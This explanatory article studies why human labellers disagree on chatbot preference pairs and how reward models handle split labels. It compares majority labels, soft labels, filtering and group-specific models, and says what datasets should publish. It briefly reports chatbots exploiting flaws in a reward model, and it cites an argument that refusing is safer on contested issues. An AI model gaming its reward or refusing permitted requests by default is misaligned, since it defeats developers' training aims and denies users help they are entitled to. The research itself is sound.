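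In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues deliberately biased the labels by flipping a growing share of those about job recommendations towards gender stereotypes. Standard reward models learned the bias, and the chatbots trained with them gave more stereotyped advice about both jobs and films. When the rewards were based on the criteria, the advice hardly changed. One criterion recorded whether a chatbot treated men and women differently, but none recorded in which direction, so the reward model could hardly learn the stereotype. This protection is limited because a developer can't directly correct behaviour that the criteria leave out. The researchers also trained the chatbots on the best of a fixed set of responses, and reinforcement learning might expose loopholes that this method didn't.

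### Ten reasons why labellers disagree

Labellers who make no mistakes may still want different things from a chatbot. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how often this happens in two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four labellers each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five labellers each). They counted a pair as contested if labellers favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference, which was the case for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

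The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to build a list of causes of disagreement, then three of the researchers classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Source of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
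| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two hot pots as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | One response declines to suggest physical punishments for a pet and the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
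| Refusal for lack of ability | One response says it can't work out a garbled sum and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | Two doubtful algorithms for the same mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that standard training is therefore wrong to treat them as noise. This is plausible but goes further than the evidence, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and no labeller judged the same item twice. If a labeller clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short response, the researchers could easily attribute the disagreement to length. Their "errors"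 category covers mistakes in the responses that labellers missed or judged differently, so no category covers a labeller's own slip.

The researchers agreed only moderately in their own classifications, with a kappa of just under 0.6 in both datasets. Still, the large share for length indicates that individual labellers often disagree about how much detail they want, whereas developers usually worry that labellers as a group favour long answers.

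### What reward models do with contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either the majority label for each pair or every individual label. They measured the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. If a model reflected divided opinion, this probability would be close to 0.5 on contested pairs.

| Type of MultiPref pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
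|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most labellers called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Training on every label made the model less confident on both contested and agreed pairs, but its confidence was still about the same on the two. In HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower on contested pairs, at 0.72 compared with 0.75 for the model trained on majority labels.

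An AI judge had the same problem, picking a winner about as often in contested MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%). When labellers were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant one 68% of the time. For ambiguous requests, it gave responses that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification. A chatbot deliberately trained to ask for clarification would score worse in such a test.

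The researchers' remedy was a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response as well as an average. Given one pair of responses that labellers disagreed on and one that they agreed on, the new model ranked the contested pair as more divisive 62% of the time in MultiPref. A standard model trained on majority labels did so 46% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The new model predicted individual labels about as accurately as the standard one. In HelpSteer2, the best result was 65%, from a model that predicted how many labellers would give each grade. These models are useful for finding items to review, but they would miss too many contested items to replace asking several people.

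Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) build on this approach in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Comparisons alone can't determine both an average score and a spread, because doubling every score and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two rough extra labels for each response, which show whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar.

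The extra labels raised the accuracy of models trained on MultiPref from 73% to between 78% and 82% on a standard test. But other AI models supplied those labels, so part of the gain may come from copying those models' judgement. A project could instead ask people to rate each response as good, middling or bad.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses the individual HelpSteer2 labels that Zhang and colleagues released, and finds that disagreements often form clusters or opposite camps. A single average and spread describe two camps badly, so the paper's method can predict a distribution of scores with several peaks.

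### Five ways to handle a split

Suppose ten labellers compare the long and short answers about the necklace, and six prefer the short one. The developer has five main options.

| Option | What training receives | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The short answer won | Prescriptive labelling |
| Dropping the pair | Nothing | Faulty items in either kind |
| Relabelling | A new set of labels | Prescriptive labelling, after a change to the guide |
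| Soft label | The short answer won with a weight of 0.6 | Descriptive labelling |
| Separate models | A different result for each group | Descriptive labelling, if the groups are known |

**Majority label.** A majority vote removes much of the noise when the guide has a right answer that labellers occasionally miss, but it overstates the majority's preference when people simply have different tastes. Suppose 60% of the public prefers short answers to a certain kind of question, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. With five labellers per pair, the short answer will win the vote on 68% of pairs, and the reward model will learn a gap of 0.77. With 25 labellers per pair, it will win on 85% of pairs, and the gap will be 1.70. Adding labellers therefore makes the model more certain, even though the public is still split 60 to 40.

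**Dropping the pair** means the reward model will later score long and short answers using only what it learned elsewhere. Dropping every split pair also removes a lot of good data. If labellers independently pick the right answer 80% of the time, three of them will split on 48% of pairs.

The best direct evidence on training only with items that people agree on comes from simulated movement tasks. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), 50 people judged each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. The researchers trained the figure on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 random pairs. They scored each result relative to the performance of a figure trained on the task's true reward, which was set to 1.

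| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 pairs with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 pairs with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the highest agreement did not meaningfully improve performance, and random pairs did better on two of the three tasks. Perhaps the pairs that everyone agreed on were too obvious to teach the model much. The lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results, so some of the disagreement was noise. The difference between the highest- and lowest-agreement sets may be understated, because only 173 pairs were usable and the two sets shared 27 of them. The result may not hold for chat responses, but it is a reason to test a filter before relying on it.

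Dropping people instead of pairs can also change the outcome, as it did for some of the panel verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues simulated.

A narrower filter is easier to defend. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that logically contradict the recorded preference but keeps labels that differ only in degree, such as whether the losing response was "normal" or "bad". This filter works well for catching mistakes in prescriptive data, but in descriptive data, a label that contradicts the recorded winner might come from someone who actually preferred the other response.

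**Relabelling.** New labels help if the project has found and fixed a gap in the guide, because the original labellers were answering a different question. If the guide hasn't changed, the project should keep the old labels and decide in advance how many more to collect. If it keeps asking until labellers agree on a pair, it will eventually get agreement by luck. Extra labels also help a descriptive project, because a few labels give only a very rough estimate of how opinion is split. If three out of four labellers prefer the short answer, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

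**Soft labels.** A soft label records the share of labellers who chose each response. The penalty for a pair becomes:

−[q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)]

Here q is the share of labellers who chose A, and P is the probability that the reward model gives to A. The penalty is lowest when P equals q, so a 60–40 split in favour of A trains the model to give A a probability of 60%. Training on each label separately has the same target, though *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that the two methods can produce different solutions.

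Fang and colleagues compared soft and majority labels. For a model trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on one test (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower on another (57.1% against 59.3%). On the second test, the majority-label model was also so overconfident that its probabilities were less accurate than answering 50% every time. Its average squared error was 0.295, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and 0.236 for the soft-label model. When the researchers used the reward models in reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained with majority labels soon got worse as it learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The one trained with soft labels did not decline in the same way. Another reward model judged the chatbots' quality, so people might have rated them differently.

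According to *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), the split among labellers is itself the truth when the uncertainty is genuine. That suits descriptive labelling, but a real split also contains slips. If repeated items reveal the rate of random flips, the project can reverse the earlier formula:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With a 20% flip rate, the correction brings an observed 68% back to 80%. It assumes that slips are equally common on every kind of pair, so it works best within groups of similar items.

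A more basic limitation is that a single reward model expresses a 60–40 split as a score gap of 0.41, whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two camps feel strongly. A chatbot trained on that score may also stop reflecting the split. If the two answers were equally likely at first and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, the chatbot will eventually give the short answer about 98% of the time.

**Separate models for groups.** Training one reward model for people who like detail and another for people who don't would preserve both views. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, that preferences change with context, and that small groups may provide too little data.

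One method trains a set of reward models without sorting people into groups. Each model votes on every pair, and the aim is for the share of models choosing a response to match the share of labellers who chose it. On average, 63% of MultiPref labellers chose the majority response. On a pair with that split, a single model that votes with the majority has a squared error of 0.14. If two out of three models vote for that response, the error is 0.001.

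In experiments on four datasets, sets of two to four models often matched labellers' splits better than any single model could. That comparison counts only which response a single model ranks higher and ignores the probability it assigns, so it is somewhat unfair to models trained on soft labels. The separate models also don't correspond to real groups of people, because endless combinations of people could produce the same splits.

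A developer can show the user several answers, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random for each request. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. A company may want a firm rule for these issues, such as refusing whenever a substantial minority considers the answer dangerous. Such a rule turns a finding about what people think into a standard for what the model should do, and the company should state this in the guide.

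### What a dataset should publish

Outsiders can't test any of these choices if a dataset contains only one final label per pair. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally came out with only combined labels, and the first release of HelpSteer2 also left out the items with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could do their study because the datasets' creators helped them release the individual labels. Publishers should include individual labels from the start, with an anonymous code for each labeller, and should keep dropped items in a separate file with the reason for dropping each one.

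They should also publish every version of the guide, including its examples, and record the date and guide version of each label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists labels that change over time as a common source of error, and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. Without dates and versions, a reader who notices a sudden preference for shorter answers can't tell whether it came from a change in the labellers' views or in the guide.

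Repeated items are just as important, because the noise correction uses the flip rate measured from them. The publisher should mark them as repeats and give the time between the two labels. If the publisher removes the second label as a duplicate, nobody can tell slips from stable views.

Information about the labellers helps others look for bias. Metcalf and colleagues published their instructions and reported that 2,033 people in 46 countries took part, each supplying between one and 1,897 labels. But the platform kept participants anonymous, and the researchers had no information about their backgrounds, so they couldn't check whether different groups judged the clips differently. In a small team, however, a labeller's age, country and profession may be enough to identify them. Publishers can reduce that risk by using broad categories, asking for consent and giving detailed records only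 to approved researchers.

Juzek and Ward report what they paid, where participants lived and whom they excluded. They complain that major technology companies obscure their feedback procedures, arguably in part to avoid scrutiny of poor working conditions. A dataset's publisher should state the hourly rate and whether labellers earned it only for work a reviewer accepted.
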